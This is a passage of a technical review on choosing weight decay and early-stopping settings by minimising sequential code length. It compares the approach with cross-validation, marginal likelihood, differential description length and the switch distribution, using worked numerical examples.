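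In the second experiment, the more predictive model was the unreliable one. The two environments were equally common, so colour alone did not help predict the label. Because 15% of the labels no longer matched the digit, predicting from shape took at least 0.61 bits per label. The watermark identified the environment, and together with the colour it determined the label exactly. To use the watermark, the network had to learn which environment each of 100 random patterns belonged to. The theory predicts that a network will use shape on medium-sized datasets and switch to the watermark on large ones. After the switch, the network is more accurate on similar data but can fail in a new environment.

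Marty and colleagues estimated the model bits for each feature by shuffling all the other features and measuring the sequential code length beyond the final loss. Separately, they trained networks on complete images at many dataset sizes. They identified the feature each network used by shuffling one feature at a time in the test images and measuring the drop in accuracy.

The predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976 across versions of the task, and most predicted points were close to the observed ones. Making colour less reliable made the networks switch to shape earlier, and adding watermark patterns delayed the switch to the watermark. The theory predicts a sudden switch because each candidate model uses a separate set of features, but the networks changed features gradually. All the networks were small, with two hidden layers, so the experiments don't show how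 accurate the predictions would be for larger networks or natural images.

Marty and colleagues kept the decay coefficient at 0.0001 and used the same stopping rule throughout, so the effect of stronger regularisation can only be inferred from their theory. If a regulariser made every model bit count twice, the switching point would double, just as if the learner had half as much data. In the invented example, a learner with 4,000 images would go back from shape to colour, because the switch would now come at 6,000. In the second experiment, the same change would help by delaying the switch to the watermark.

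In practice, weight decay penalises squared weights, not bits, so its effect also depends on how large the weights for each feature need to be. Early stopping favours whichever feature the network learns first. In the Muon experiments, that could be a bright pixel that revealed the label.

Validation data from the same source as the training data would reveal only one of these two mistakes. A network that relies on colour will have a higher validation loss than one that relies on shape, which is a reason to weaken the regularisation. But a network that relies on the watermark will have the lowest validation loss, even though it may fail in a new environment.

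## Can weight decay and stopping time be tuned by minimising code length?

One can compute the sequential code length for several decay coefficients and stopping rules and keep the combination with the shortest code. Elmoznino and colleagues suggest this in the caption of their graph comparing learners with and without regularisation, but did not try it. Other researchers have tested closely related ideas, mostly on small problems.

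### Running the search

The candidates could be every combination of eight decay coefficients and eight stopping rules, which makes 64 learners. The search then has four steps:

1. Shuffle the examples once and divide them into blocks. Every candidate uses the same order and the same blocks.
2. For each candidate and each block, train a network on all the earlier labels and add up the bits it needs for the labels in the block.
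3. Choose the candidate with the smallest total.
4. Train a final network with that setting on all the data.

A patience rule has to hold out some of the already sent labels for validation, whereas a fixed number of epochs lets the final network train on every label.

The table shows a search over three decay coefficients with 1,000 binary labels (the numbers are invented).

| Labels | Bits, λ = 0.0001 | Bits, λ = 0.001 | Bits, λ = 0.01 |
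|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 101–200 | 75 | 58 | 52 |
| 201–400 | 104 | 84 | 86 |
| 401–1,000 | 168 | 170 | 210 |
| Total | 447 | 412 | 448 |

The search picks λ = 0.001, although the strongest decay did best on the second block and the weakest did best on the last.

Under the Gaussian code, the right weight decay coefficient λ is inversely proportional to the number of examples, so it seems better to tune the Gaussian's width, σ, and set λ = 1/(iσ²) when training on i labels. A fixed number of epochs needs no such correction, at least in linear regression, because the best stopping time (about 1/λ) and the number of steps in an epoch are both proportional to the number of examples.

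### Cost compared with validation

With a single validation split, one trains each candidate once and tests it on held-out examples. With k-fold cross-validation, one divides the data into k parts, holds out each part in turn and averages the k results. The next table compares the training time of both methods with that of the sequential search, in units of one full training run on all the data. It assumes that training time is proportional to the number of examples.

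| Method | Training per candidate | Share of labels scored | Share of data used to train the scoring networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single split, 20% held out | 0.8 | 20% | 80% |
| Five-fold cross-validation | 4 | 100% | 80% |
| Sequential, retraining when the data double | about 1 | 100% | 0–50% |
| Sequential, ten equal blocks | 4.5 | 100% | 0–90% |
| Sequential, retraining after each of 10,000 labels | about 5,000 | 100% | 0–99.99% |

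With 64 candidates and a final run on all the data, the single split takes about 52 units of compute, five-fold cross-validation takes 257, and the sequential search that needs the least compute takes 65. That search tests on every label, but it scores half of them with a network trained on only half the data.

Sequential code length is closely related to cross-validation. The number of bits needed to encode the i-th label, averaged over random orderings of the examples, is the expected loss of a network trained on i − 1 random examples and tested on another. The average code length for all n labels is therefore the sum of the cross-validation losses for every training-set size from 0 to n − 1. Leave-one-out cross-validation, which holds out one example at a time, measures only the loss at size n − 1.

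A sequential search is most attractive when data are scarce. *Early Stopping without a Validation Set* (2017) points out that a larger validation set makes stopping decisions more reliable but leaves fewer examples for training. In *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025), Bornschein, Lyle and colleagues propose sequential scoring for small datasets. They note that cross-validation uses data less efficiently, but that deep learning projects usually have enough data for this not to matter.

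They also avoid retraining from scratch by updating one network after each new example while replaying earlier ones, so a single run produces both the score and the final weights. As with other uses of replay, the score applies to this training procedure, not to ordinary training on shuffled data.

Tuning may not require trying every candidate. *Early-stopped aggregation* (2026) describes a search over model sizes that starts with the simplest model and stops when the variational free energy, which is the bits-back code length, increases. A similar search could start with strong decay and weaken it until the code gets longer. It might stop too soon, though, because Yilmaz and Heckel found that test performance peaked at two separate strengths of the L2 penalty.

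For the looped transformers in Musat's theorem, one sequential run might replace the search for the right penalty. That penalty depends only on the logarithm of C, the length of the best two-part code, and a sequential code length could serve as a rough estimate of C.

### The price of choosing

The receiver must know which setting the sender chose. Naming one of 64 settings takes 6 bits, which hardly matters when the labels take thousands of bits. The sender can instead use 1 bit for a common default setting and 7 bits for each of the other 63.

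The same 6 bits limit how much a search can gain by luck. For any code chosen in advance, the chance that it encodes the labels in at least k fewer bits than the true probabilities would is at most 2^−k. With 64 such codes, the chance that at least one does so is at most 64 × 2^−k, or 2^−(k−6). The best of 64 settings therefore has less than a one-in-a-thousand chance of using at least 16 fewer bits than the true probabilities would.

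The search can still miss the best of the 64 settings. Suppose two settings' code lengths for the same label differ by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.5 bits. Over 1,000 labels, the difference between their totals has a standard deviation of about 16 bits. The 35-bit lead in the example is about twice that, but a 5-bit lead could easily be due to chance.

The number of bits needed to specify the chosen setting grows with the number of settings the search could have chosen, not just the number it tried. Specifying the best of 1,024 random seeds takes 10 bits, and specifying one of a million settings takes 20. Giving each of 12,000 weights its own choice of eight decay coefficients takes 36,000 bits, enough to encode a great deal of information about the labels. An automatic search that left these bits out of the code length could easily overfit.

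### Describing the learner itself

A setting is only part of what the receiver needs to know. Bornschein, Li and Rannen-Triki (2024), in *Transformers for Supervised Online Continual Learning*, write the full code length as

L(D) = L(M) + L(D|M),

where L(D|M) is the sequential code length and M is everything needed to make the predictions, including the architecture, the starting weights, the optimiser and its settings. They suggest the length of the source code as an upper bound on L(M), together with the software libraries it uses.

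The bits needed to send the training code matter when measuring how much a network compresses a dataset. Blier and Ollivier's sequential code for the MNIST labels takes about 4,100 bits, and a training script of 2,000 characters would add 16,000 bits before compression. The total would still be far below the 199,000 bits needed without a model. Including the libraries, which can take many millions of bits, would push the total above that figure, so the claim that the network compresses the labels assumes that the receiver already has the libraries.

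Most of L(M) cancels in tuning because the candidates share it. The 2024 paper ignores L(M) because the methods it compares differ by only a few lines of code, but it recommends counting L(M) when comparing very different methods.

Counting L(M) also prevents cheating. A script that contained the first 100 binary labels would save up to 100 bits in the sequential code, but the script would be at least 100 bits longer if the labels were random. A subtler problem is that when researchers have spent years improving an architecture on the same public dataset, the design may contain some information about the labels that nobody has counted.

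Pretrained language models are an extreme case, because two billion weights at 16 bits each take 32 billion bits to send, far more than the model could save when encoding a small set of labels. If every candidate starts from the same pretrained weights, those weights do not affect the choice between decay coefficients. The code length for the labels is still misleading if those labels were in the pretraining data.

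### Marginal likelihood as a code length

Bayesian statisticians have long used a version of this method. A Bayesian learner starts with a prior distribution over the weights and updates it after every example. It predicts the next label by averaging over all weights, giving more influence to those that fit the earlier data. The marginal likelihood P(D) is the probability of the whole dataset, averaged over the prior. By the chain rule of probability,

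−log₂ P(D) = −Σ log₂ P(yᵢ | earlier labels),

leaving out the inputs. The right-hand side is the learner's sequential code length.

For example, suppose a coin's chance θ of landing heads is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The Bayesian probabilities for the sequence heads, heads, tails are 1/2, 2/3 and 1/4 in turn. Their product is 1/12, so the code length is 3.58 bits. For a given θ, the sequence has probability θ²(1 − θ), and averaging this over all values of θ also gives 1/12.

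An L2 penalty corresponds to a Gaussian prior with standard deviation σ, so the σ with the highest marginal likelihood determines the decay coefficient. Suppose a linear model has ten equally strong directions (s = 1), and its best-fitting weights b\* have a mean square of 0.05, of which 0.01 comes from noise in the labels. The marginal likelihood is highest when the prior variance plus the noise variance equals the observed mean square, so σ² = 0.04. The coefficient is then λ = 0.01/0.04 = 0.25, and ridge regression multiplies each weight by 1/(1 + 0.25) = 0.8. This is the right amount of shrinkage on average, because a fifth of the mean square was noise.

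David MacKay applied this approach to neural networks in *A Practical Bayesian Framework for Backpropagation Networks* (1992). MacKay approximated the distribution over weights by a Gaussian centred on the trained weights, with a width that depends on the curvature of the loss. At the highest marginal likelihood,

σ² = Σ wᵢ² / γ,

where γ is the number of effective parameters from the section on early stopping. One can start with a guess for σ, train, apply the formula and repeat. In the linear example, the shrunken weights have a sum of squares of 0.32 and γ is 8, which again gives σ² = 0.04.

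The method needs no validation data and can set several coefficients at once. MacKay tested it on predicting the position of a robot arm. With one decay coefficient for the whole network, marginal likelihood was a poor guide to test error. It became a good one when the input weights, biases and output weights each had their own coefficient. The method is hard to apply to large networks because the marginal likelihood depends on the determinant of a matrix of curvatures with one row and one column per weight.

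### Adding up training losses

Lyle, Schut and colleagues estimate marginal likelihood from ordinary training losses in *A Bayesian Perspective on Training Speed and Model Selection* (2020). Before each new example, they draw one set of weights from the posterior given the earlier examples and measure its loss on the new one. The sum of these losses is, on average, at least as large as the Bayesian code length, because a single draw predicts less well than the average over all weights.

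In the coin example, a learner that draws one value of θ before the first toss needs 1.44 bits on average to encode that toss, instead of 1 bit. Lyle and colleagues prove that the extra bits for each example equal the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the distributions over weights before and after the learner sees that example, so there are more extra bits when the learner learns more from it. Averaging the predictions of several draws reduces the extra bits.

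In linear regression with more weights than examples and no noise, gradient descent can produce these draws if it starts from weights drawn from the prior and trains to convergence on the earlier examples. Lyle and colleagues extend the result to infinitely wide networks.

One test of the estimates used linear models on data with 30 inputs, where the first 15 were noisy copies of the label and the rest were noise. The candidate models each used the first k inputs, for different values of k. The same k scored best under every estimate and under the exact marginal likelihood.

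For ordinary networks trained with SGD, Lyle and colleagues report only a correlation. On FashionMNIST, a dataset of small clothing images, architectures with a lower sum of training losses tended to have a lower test loss. The architectures differed in depth, width and filter size, not in weight decay.

Weight decay would probably be harder to tune this way. The sum is a valid code length only for the first epoch, when decay has little time to act. With a learning rate of 0.1, a coefficient of 0.0005 and batches of 128, decay shrinks the weights by only about 2% during one epoch on 50,000 images. Decay matters more over many epochs, but losses after the first epoch are on labels the network has already seen. Adding them up would favour weak decay because it lets the network fit the training data more closely.

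### Choosing the stopping time without validation data

*Early Stopping is Nonparametric Variational Inference* (Maclaurin, Duvenaud and Adams, 2015) also gives a Bayesian version of early stopping, based on how training changes a distribution of random starting weights. If this distribution matches the prior, describing the weights takes no bits under a bits-back code. As training pulls different starting points towards the same solution, the distribution narrows and the weights take more bits to describe, while the labels take fewer because the network fits them better. The total code length is an upper bound on −log₂ of the marginal likelihood, and training should stop when it is smallest.

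We can calculate this exactly for linear regression. The cloud's width along a direction of strength s shrinks by a factor of e^(−ts). In the next table, the best weight b\* equals the prior's standard deviation, and encoding the labels with the random starting weight takes 144 extra bits.

| Training time × strength (ts) | Bits for the weight | Extra bits for the labels | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
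| 0 | 0.00 | 144.27 | 144.27 |
| 1 | 1.11 | 19.52 | 20.63 |
| 2.6 | 3.65 | 0.80 | 4.45 |
| 5 | 7.20 | 0.01 | 7.21 |
| 10 | 14.43 | 0.00 | 14.43 |

The total is smallest near ts = 2.6. After that, the cloud keeps narrowing and the bound keeps rising, even though the predictions hardly change. Maclaurin and colleagues acknowledge this weakness, and it means a rising bound is not always a sign of overfitting.

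For a neural network, they estimate how much the cloud narrows at each step from the curvature of the loss at the current weights. This adds a small amount of computation per step, which grows in proportion to the number of weights. But the estimate assumes that the curvature is below 0.68/η in every direction, where η is the learning rate. Under gradient descent, sharpness often rises to about 2/η (see the section on weight decay), where the estimate fails.

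The method worked in a small test. Maclaurin and colleagues trained an unregularised network with 100 hidden units to predict Boston house prices. Their estimate of the marginal likelihood, which used only training data, peaked at about the same training step as the likelihood of held-out data.

The estimate was less successful at choosing the size of a network. On 50,000 MNIST digits, it was highest with 30 hidden units, while the test likelihood was highest with 300. Maclaurin and colleagues think this is probably because some weights matter early in training but become irrelevant later, and the estimate still counts the bits for narrowing them. In another test on MNIST, they changed the optimiser so that it stopped adjusting weights with very small gradients. A moderate version of this change improved the bound but made the test error worse. They conclude that a validation set is still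 more practical.

The method also works poorly for tuning weight decay. Suppose decay shrinks a weight that has no effect on the predictions to a tenth of its starting value. The cloud for that weight becomes ten times narrower, which adds 2.6 bits to the bound. With a million such weights, the bound rises by 2.6 million bits, although the function is unchanged. Maclaurin and colleagues therefore recommend leaving the penalty out of the loss and using the prior only to draw the starting weights.

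### Leaving out the first examples

The closest tests of the original idea leave out the start of the sequence. Abolfazli, Høst-Madsen and Zhang (2019), in *Differential Description Length for Hyperparameter Selection in Machine Learning*, train on the first m examples without counting any bits, then encode the remaining n − m sequentially. Dividing the number of bits by n − m gives the differential description length:

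(C(n) − C(m)) / (n − m),

where C(i) is the sequential code length of the first i labels. The result estimates the loss on new data. The full code length is a less direct estimate, because it includes predictions from networks that have seen almost nothing.

With m = 0, this is the ordinary sequential code length per label. If the network never retrains after the first m examples, this is the loss on a validation set. In the invented search above, leaving out the first 200 labels gives 272, 254 and 296 bits, so λ = 0.001 still gives the shortest code. Leaving out the first 400 favours λ = 0.0001 by 2 bits, which is too small a difference to rely on.

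Abolfazli and colleagues analyse the choice of m for a binary label that depends on an input with K possible values. The estimate is too high if m is small, because it includes poor early predictions, and noisy if m is large, because few labels are left to average over. With K = 10, n = 1,000 and their noise constant set to 1, their approximation gives a typical error of 0.046 bits per label for m = 10, 0.038 for m = 100 and 0.046 for m = 500. The exact choice of m therefore matters little. The best fraction of labels to leave out shrinks as the dataset grows and is larger for more complex models.

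One test of differential description length used polynomials of degree up to 20, fitted to 500 noisy points from the curve sin(3x). The task was to choose the L2 coefficient λ, and the code length excluded the first 250 points. The test compared the method with cross-validation on a 25% hold-out set and with a Bayesian method based on marginal likelihood. Differential description length chose the best λ in nearly half the runs and gave lower test loss overall than either alternative.

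The comparison with cross-validation was not quite fair, because the polynomial chosen by cross-validation was fitted to only 75% of the points, while the method's polynomial was fitted to all of them. In practice one would refit on all the data after choosing λ, so some of the method's advantage may have come from the extra points rather than from a better choice of λ. When choosing the degree of the polynomial without a penalty, the method again did better than cross-validation, and it also beat a traditional MDL formula. However, both the method and cross-validation occasionally made very poor choices.

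The second test was on IMDB film reviews, which a network had to classify as positive or negative. The input recorded which of the 5,000 most common words appeared in a review, and the hidden layers had 16 units each, with dropout. Abolfazli and colleagues ran 50 trials, each on a random fifth of the 25,000 training reviews. They encoded only the last 20% of each sample, in five blocks. The method gave a better L2 coefficient than a 20% hold-out set did in most trials. The paper graphs the distribution of results but does not give an average improvement.

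The way Abolfazli and colleagues trained the network casts some doubt on this result. They first trained it on all 5,000 reviews, then continued on the first 4,000 with a higher learning rate so that it would "unlearn" the other 1,000. They then added the five blocks back one at a time. They did this to keep the successive networks similar, but any memory of the last 1,000 labels would make those labels look easier to predict. The total would then not be a valid code length, because the receiver could not have started from the same weights. The error would probably favour weak penalties, which let a network remember more. They recognise that the network must forget these labels, but report no test of whether it did.

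This procedure also takes roughly two and a half times as much training per candidate as using the hold-out set. Starting from random weights would avoid the leak and take about half as much training, with the same short updates for the five blocks.

*Differential Description Length for Hyperparameter Selection in Supervised Learning*, a later version of the work, compares the method with leave-one-out cross-validation on linear regression with 20 inputs, 120 observations and an L1 penalty, repeated 5,000 times. Differential description length was more likely than cross-validation to choose a penalty with a low test loss when the first quarter of the observations was left out. Test loss rose sharply when the fraction left out was close to zero. Abolfazli and colleagues chose one quarter because it worked well on this same problem, which gave their method a small advantage. The paper also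 reports the IMDB comparison, again over 50 runs and with the same outcome.

Both papers mention early stopping as a setting the method could choose, but neither tests it.

### Recent tests on language models

The 2025 paper by Bornschein and colleagues comes closest to tuning the stopping time of modern networks. They fine-tuned Gemma-2, a family of language models from Google, by training it further on examples of a particular task. They searched over three learning rates and five numbers of epochs, from 1 to 15, but did not vary weight decay. Naming one of the 15 combinations takes 3.9 bits.

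The experiments used 23 reasoning tasks from the BIG-Bench Hard benchmark, usually with 150 examples for training and 100 for testing. The setting with the best sequential predictions was chosen for each task. The worked example measures accuracy rather than bits, so this is a test of sequential selection rather than of code length itself.

The next table compares a setting chosen for each task with one setting for all tasks. In the last three rows, the prompt also included a few solved examples, in both training and testing. The figures are average test accuracies, with a margin of about 2 percentage points.

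| Training | Model size | 30 examples, own setting | 30 examples, shared setting | 150 examples, own setting | 150 examples, shared setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 2 billion | 27.3% | 25.6% | 50.7% | 46.3% |
| Fine-tuning | 9 billion | 52.8% | 49.8% | 69.7% | 60.2% |
| Fine-tuning | 27 billion | 62.6% | 60.3% | 72.6% | 66.7% |
| With examples in prompt | 2 billion | 55.3% | 54.9% | 67.5% | 65.4% |
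| With examples in prompt | 9 billion | 68.8% | 69.1% | 78.7% | 77.7% |
| With examples in prompt | 27 billion | 72.3% | 72.6% | 81.8% | 79.1% |

Choosing a separate setting for each task helped most in ordinary fine-tuning with 150 examples, even though Bornschein and colleagues had used test results from all the tasks to pick the shared setting. With 30 examples and solved examples in the prompt, separate settings made no clear difference.

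The largest gain, 9.5 points for the 9-billion-parameter model, shrinks to 1.6 points in a fairer comparison, which is within the margin of error. The same model reached 68.1% with ordinary training on shuffled data, again with one shared setting, and 69.7% with sequential selection. The advantage of sequential selection is that it needs no held-out data, whereas choosing the shared setting relied on many test examples.

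Sequential selection also saved computation. Testing each setting on 100 held-out examples at six points in training required 600 generated answers, compared with 150 for the sequential score. Held-out testing took half to two thirds of the total running time.

The experiment did not tune the settings for each task with a validation split or cross-validation, so it cannot show whether sequential selection chooses better settings than those methods. Nobody seems to have published that comparison for networks trained from scratch, with weight decay and stopping time chosen together and total bits as the score.

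## When does the shortest code pick the wrong setting?

Choosing by code length goes wrong when one setting predicts better from small samples and another from the full dataset. The sequential code length adds up the losses at every sample size, but someone who trains a network once and then uses it only needs a low loss at the final size.

In an invented example, each label takes 0.6 bits to encode with strong decay. With weak decay, each of the first 1,000 labels takes 1.0 bit, because the network overfits, and each label after that takes 0.5 bits.

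| Labels so far | Total bits, strong decay | Total bits, weak decay | Shorter total | Better on the next label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 600 | 1,000 | Strong | Weak |
| 2,000 | 1,200 | 1,500 | Strong | Weak |
| 5,000 | 3,000 | 3,000 | Tie | Weak |
| 10,000 | 6,000 | 5,500 | Weak | Weak |

Weak decay predicts better from label 1,001 onwards, but by then its code is 400 bits longer. It saves only 0.1 bits per label, so it needs another 4,000 labels to catch up. With 3,000 labels, strong decay would still have the shortest code, and choosing it would mean that the final network needs 0.1 bits more for every new label than it would with weak decay. If weak decay saved only 0.01 bits per label, catching up would take 40,000 labels, but the wrong choice would add only 0.01 bits per new label.

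Strong decay is still the right choice for someone who has to transmit those 3,000 labels, or predict each one as it arrives. *Marginal and Joint Cross-Entropies & Predictives for Online Bayesian Inference* (2022) makes the same distinction between the total loss over a sequence, which measures how well a model adapts to new data, and the expected loss on a single new example, which measures how well a fixed model performs.

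### The catch-up phenomenon

This delay is called the catch-up phenomenon. *Catching Up Faster by Switching Sooner* (van Erven, Grünwald and de Rooij, 2008) demonstrates it by encoding Oscar Wilde's *The Picture of Dorian Gray* one character at a time with two models. One predicts each character from the previous character, and the other from the previous two. The second model has far more probabilities to learn because it needs a separate set for every pair of characters.

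The one-character model predicted better for about the first 100,000 characters, by which point its total code was roughly 40,000 bits shorter. The two-character model then predicted better, but its total code stayed longer until about character 310,000 because it saved an average of only 0.19 bits per character over that stretch.

Bayesian averaging does not solve the problem. A mixture of the two models with equal starting weights gives a code at most 1 bit longer than the shorter of their codes. But it weights each model by how well it has predicted all the characters so far, so after 100,000 characters the two-character model has a weight of about 2^−40,000. The mixture keeps predicting like the one-character model until character 310,000.

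Van Erven and colleagues instead propose the switch distribution, which averages over sequences of models. In the decay example, encoding 5,000 labels takes 2,600 bits with strong decay for the first 1,000 and weak decay for the rest, compared with 3,000 bits for either setting alone. The code must also account for when the switch happens. Under one prior they suggest, a switch after n labels has probability 1/(n(n + 1)), which adds about 20 bits for n = 1,000. Weak decay saves that many bits in 200 labels, so the switch distribution would start to favour it at around label 1,200 instead of 5,000.

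The algorithm keeps a weight for each candidate. After each label, it multiplies that weight by the probability the candidate gave to the label. It then redistributes a small share of the total weight, about 1/n after n labels, among all the candidates, so a candidate that starts badly can always recover quickly. The algorithm also reserves part of the weight for the possibility that it never needs to switch again, so if one candidate stays best, it eventually settles on that candidate.

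The running time is proportional to the number of candidates times the number of labels, and is negligible compared with the time needed to train the networks. On the novel, the code was about 40,000 bits shorter than with ordinary Bayesian averaging. Using only the model with the highest current weight, instead of an average, lengthened the code by just a few bits.

The proofs cover simpler models than neural networks, and the prediction guarantees apply to averaging candidates rather than picking one. They also exclude searches in which the number of candidates grows exponentially with the sample size.

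A Bayesian could object that the models or priors are at fault. Under the Bayesian mixture's own distribution, the probability that another code beats it by 40,000 bits is at most 2^−40,000, so if this happens, one should look for better models. Van Erven and colleagues reply that correct priors may be impossible to obtain in practice. The objection is partly justified for weight decay, because using the same coefficient at every sample size amounts to changing the prior as the data arrive, which is easy to correct.

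### What to keep fixed as the sample grows

For a Gaussian prior with standard deviation σ on the weights, the right decay coefficient after i labels is λ = 1/(iσ²), as explained in the section on weight decay. It falls as i increases because each label adds to the total loss while the prior stays the same.

In one example, a linear model has 100 weights, each drawn from a distribution with variance 0.01. The inputs vary equally in all directions, and the noise variance is 1. With squared error, the best λ is also proportional to the noise variance, which makes it 100/i here. The expected squared error beyond the noise is (0.01λ² + 1/i)/(1 + λ)² per weight, and the table gives the sum over all 100 weights.

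| Examples | λ = 1 | λ = 0.1 | λ = 0.01 | λ = 100/i |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.83 | 0.98 | 0.50 |
| 1,000 | 0.275 | 0.091 | 0.098 | 0.091 |
| 10,000 | 0.253 | 0.017 | 0.010 | 0.010 |

In this model, the single λ that minimises the total error over a range of sample sizes is the average of the best values at those sizes. From 100 to 10,000 examples, that average is about 0.047, nearly five times the best value at 10,000. Using the average for the final model makes its excess error 12% higher than the best value would.

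Searching over σ and recomputing λ at each sample size, as the previous section suggested, avoids this. The same σ is best at every sample size, so on average the total and the final loss are lowest at the same setting. The same correction applies to an ordinary validation split. A coefficient tuned on 80% of the data should be multiplied by 0.8 before training on all of it. This rule is only a starting point in normalised layers, where decay mainly controls the effective learning rate.

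The stopping time should also change with the sample size. The best stopping time for a direction of strength s is about ln(1 + s/λ\*)/s, where λ\* is the best ridge penalty (see the section on early stopping). This time grows in proportion to the number of examples in weak directions, but only logarithmically in strong ones. In the example, where every direction has s = 1, it rises from 0.69 at 100 examples to 4.6 at 10,000.

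Training for a fixed number of epochs would increase the time from 0.69 to 69, far beyond the best value. But the excess error would be only 0.0100 instead of 0.0099, because with 10,000 examples the noise in the fitted weights is small. A fixed number of steps would keep the time at 0.69 and give an excess error of 0.25. Fixing the number of epochs is therefore safer than fixing the number of steps, although a network large enough to memorise 10,000 noisy labels could still overfit.

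A patience rule should also count epochs rather than steps. With batches of 50, ten steps are five passes through 100 examples but a twentieth of a pass through 10,000. The minimum improvement the rule requires should shrink as the validation set grows. If 10% of the examples are used for validation, going from 100 to 10,000 examples increases the validation set from 10 to 1,000 labels and reduces the random error in its average loss by a factor of ten.

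### How marginal likelihood misranks models

Learning curves can also cross for other reasons. Lotfi, Izmailov and colleagues (2022) studied this in *Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization* using marginal likelihood, which corresponds to the sequential code length of a Bayesian learner. They generated noisy points from a sum of sine and cosine waves with nine frequencies, then compared a model that included all nine with one that included only the lowest three.

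The nine-frequency model predicted better after about 50 points, but the three-frequency model had the higher marginal likelihood until there were 297 points. At 100 points, the three-frequency model's code was about 36 bits shorter. When Lotfi and colleagues scored only the last 15 of those 100 points, the nine-frequency model did better.

The conflict disappeared when the prior matched the true coefficients. Their standard deviation was 1/d² for frequency d, but both models had used a standard deviation of 1 for every coefficient. With the matching prior, the nine-frequency model did well on both small and large samples. The equivalent weight decay penalizes the ninth frequency 6,561 times as strongly as the first, which a single weight decay coefficient can't reproduce.

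Lotfi and colleagues also compared 25 image networks of different depths and widths on CIFAR-100 at three fixed strengths of weight decay. Under the strongest decay, networks with a higher estimated marginal likelihood tended to have higher test accuracy. As decay got weaker, this correlation became increasingly negative, even though the strength of decay hardly affected accuracy.

Some of the negative correlation may come from the estimate, which treats the distribution over weights as a single Gaussian peak and penalises networks with many weights. The correlation became positive when each layer had its own tuned decay coefficient, but it was still negative among the purely convolutional networks when the whole network shared one tuned coefficient.

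Fong and Holmes (2019), in *On the marginal likelihood and cross-validation*, explain why the width of the prior matters so much. They prove that the link to cross-validation from the previous section is exact, with the log marginal likelihood equal to the sum of the cross-validation scores for every possible number of held-out examples. When all n examples are held out, the model has no training data, so the score depends only on the prior. A tenth of the terms come from predictions that use, on average, less than 5% of the data.

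Fong and Holmes illustrate the problem with 100 noisy points from a line of slope 0.5. They compared a constant, a line and a quadratic, with different prior variances for the non-intercept coefficients. The table shows how many more bits the constant and the quadratic take than the line, converted from natural-log units. The last two columns leave out the first 10% of the points and rescale the result to 100 points.

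| Prior variance | Constant, all points | Quadratic, all points | Constant, first 10% left out | Quadratic, first 10% left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.7 | 0.8 | 4.9 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 3.7 | 2.2 | 4.4 | 1.6 |
| 10,000 | −2.9 | 8.8 | 4.2 | 2.0 |

Raising the prior variance from 1 to 10,000 hardly changes the fitted line, but it makes the prior 100 times wider. That adds about log₂ 100 = 6.6 bits for each coefficient, so the line's code gets 6.6 bits longer and the quadratic's about 13. The constant then has the shortest code, although the data have a slope. Leaving out the first 10% of the points fixes this, but leaving out more makes the quadratic harder to reject. With the widest prior, the line's lead over the quadratic falls from 2.0 bits to 0.3 when 90% of the points are left out.

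The penalty for a wide prior probably matters less for networks trained by gradient descent. They start from the same small random weights whatever the decay coefficient, and the sender can encode the first block with equal probabilities, so weak decay doesn't make the earliest predictions arbitrarily bad. But the networks' learning curves can cross. On CIFAR-10, Lotfi and colleagues found that DenseNet121 and GoogLeNet learned faster than ResNet-18 and VGG19 but ranked below them with more data. This is evidence against the general link between training speed and marginal likelihood that Lyle and colleagues proposed.

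### The dispute over leaving out early predictions

Lotfi and colleagues recommend a conditional marginal likelihood, which leaves out the predictions for the first part of the sequence, as differential description length does. In their image experiments, it correlated positively with test accuracy at every strength of decay. The largest convolutional networks were an exception because they were accurate but overconfident, and calibrating their probabilities improved the correlation. A search over very many settings can still overfit even when early predictions are left out.

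In *On Bayesian Model Selection*, a blog post for the machine-learning conference ICLR, Andreas Kirsch questions whether the conditional likelihood improves on ordinary validation. He found that one experiment in the first version of Lotfi and colleagues' paper had mistakenly measured validation loss instead, using predictions averaged over several samples of the weights. Lotfi and colleagues corrected the error and got the same overall result, but the averaged validation loss had correlated with test accuracy better than the corrected conditional likelihood did.

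Lotfi and colleagues respond that most of their experiments used exact calculations and were unaffected, and that they did not intend to replace cross-validation. In their rerun, validation loss did worse than the conditional likelihood, but Kirsch notes that this time the validation loss came from a single set of weights instead of an average.

The dispute does not weaken the case against full marginal likelihood, and both sides think later predictions are a better guide to generalisation. It gives little reason to prefer conditional marginal likelihood to a validation set when data are plentiful.

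Leaving out early predictions can also fail on a simple problem. Kirsch compared three combinations of prior width and noise level in a linear regression with 64 inputs and up to 500 training examples. The full marginal likelihood did not identify the combination that predicted best. Leaving out the predictions for the first half of the data identified it only after about 400 examples.

### A short code from the wrong noise model

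A learner with a short code can also make poor predictions if the user measures error in something other than bits. Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, constructed a regression problem where this happens. For each example, they tossed a fair coin. On heads, x was a random number between −1 and 1 and y was noise. On tails, x and y were both 0. The best prediction is therefore always y = 0, and half the examples fit it perfectly.

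The learner was a Bayesian mixture of polynomials up to degree 50 that assumed the same noise variance everywhere. After 100 examples, its average curve clearly overfitted. The same learner did very well without the perfect examples. Bayesian ridge regression also overfitted in a similar test, and it recovered only with far more data than it would have needed with a correct noise model.

No single polynomial with constant noise can describe data that are exact at x = 0 and noisy elsewhere. A mixture of wiggly curves can come closer, roughly because the curves agree near 0 and spread out elsewhere. The mixture encodes the data in fewer bits than the best single curve, even though its average predicts y less accurately. Grünwald and van Ommen consider standard Bayesian inference fine for someone who wants a low log-loss, but not for someone who wants small squared errors.

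Their remedy is to give the data less weight by multiplying the log-likelihood by a number η between 0 and 1. They call η a learning rate, but it is unrelated to the step size in gradient descent. In ridge regression with a fixed noise variance, multiplying the log-likelihood by η has the same effect as dividing λ by η, so η = 0.4 is equivalent to making the penalty 2.5 times as strong.

One might choose the η with the shortest sequential code, but this does not work. Grünwald and van Ommen found that it gives a value close to 1 and does not improve the predictions, because the overfitted mixture is exactly what makes the code short. Their method, SafeBayes, replaces the ordinary loss for each label,

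−log₂ E[p(yᵢ | xᵢ, θ)],

with

E[−log₂ p(yᵢ | xᵢ, θ)],

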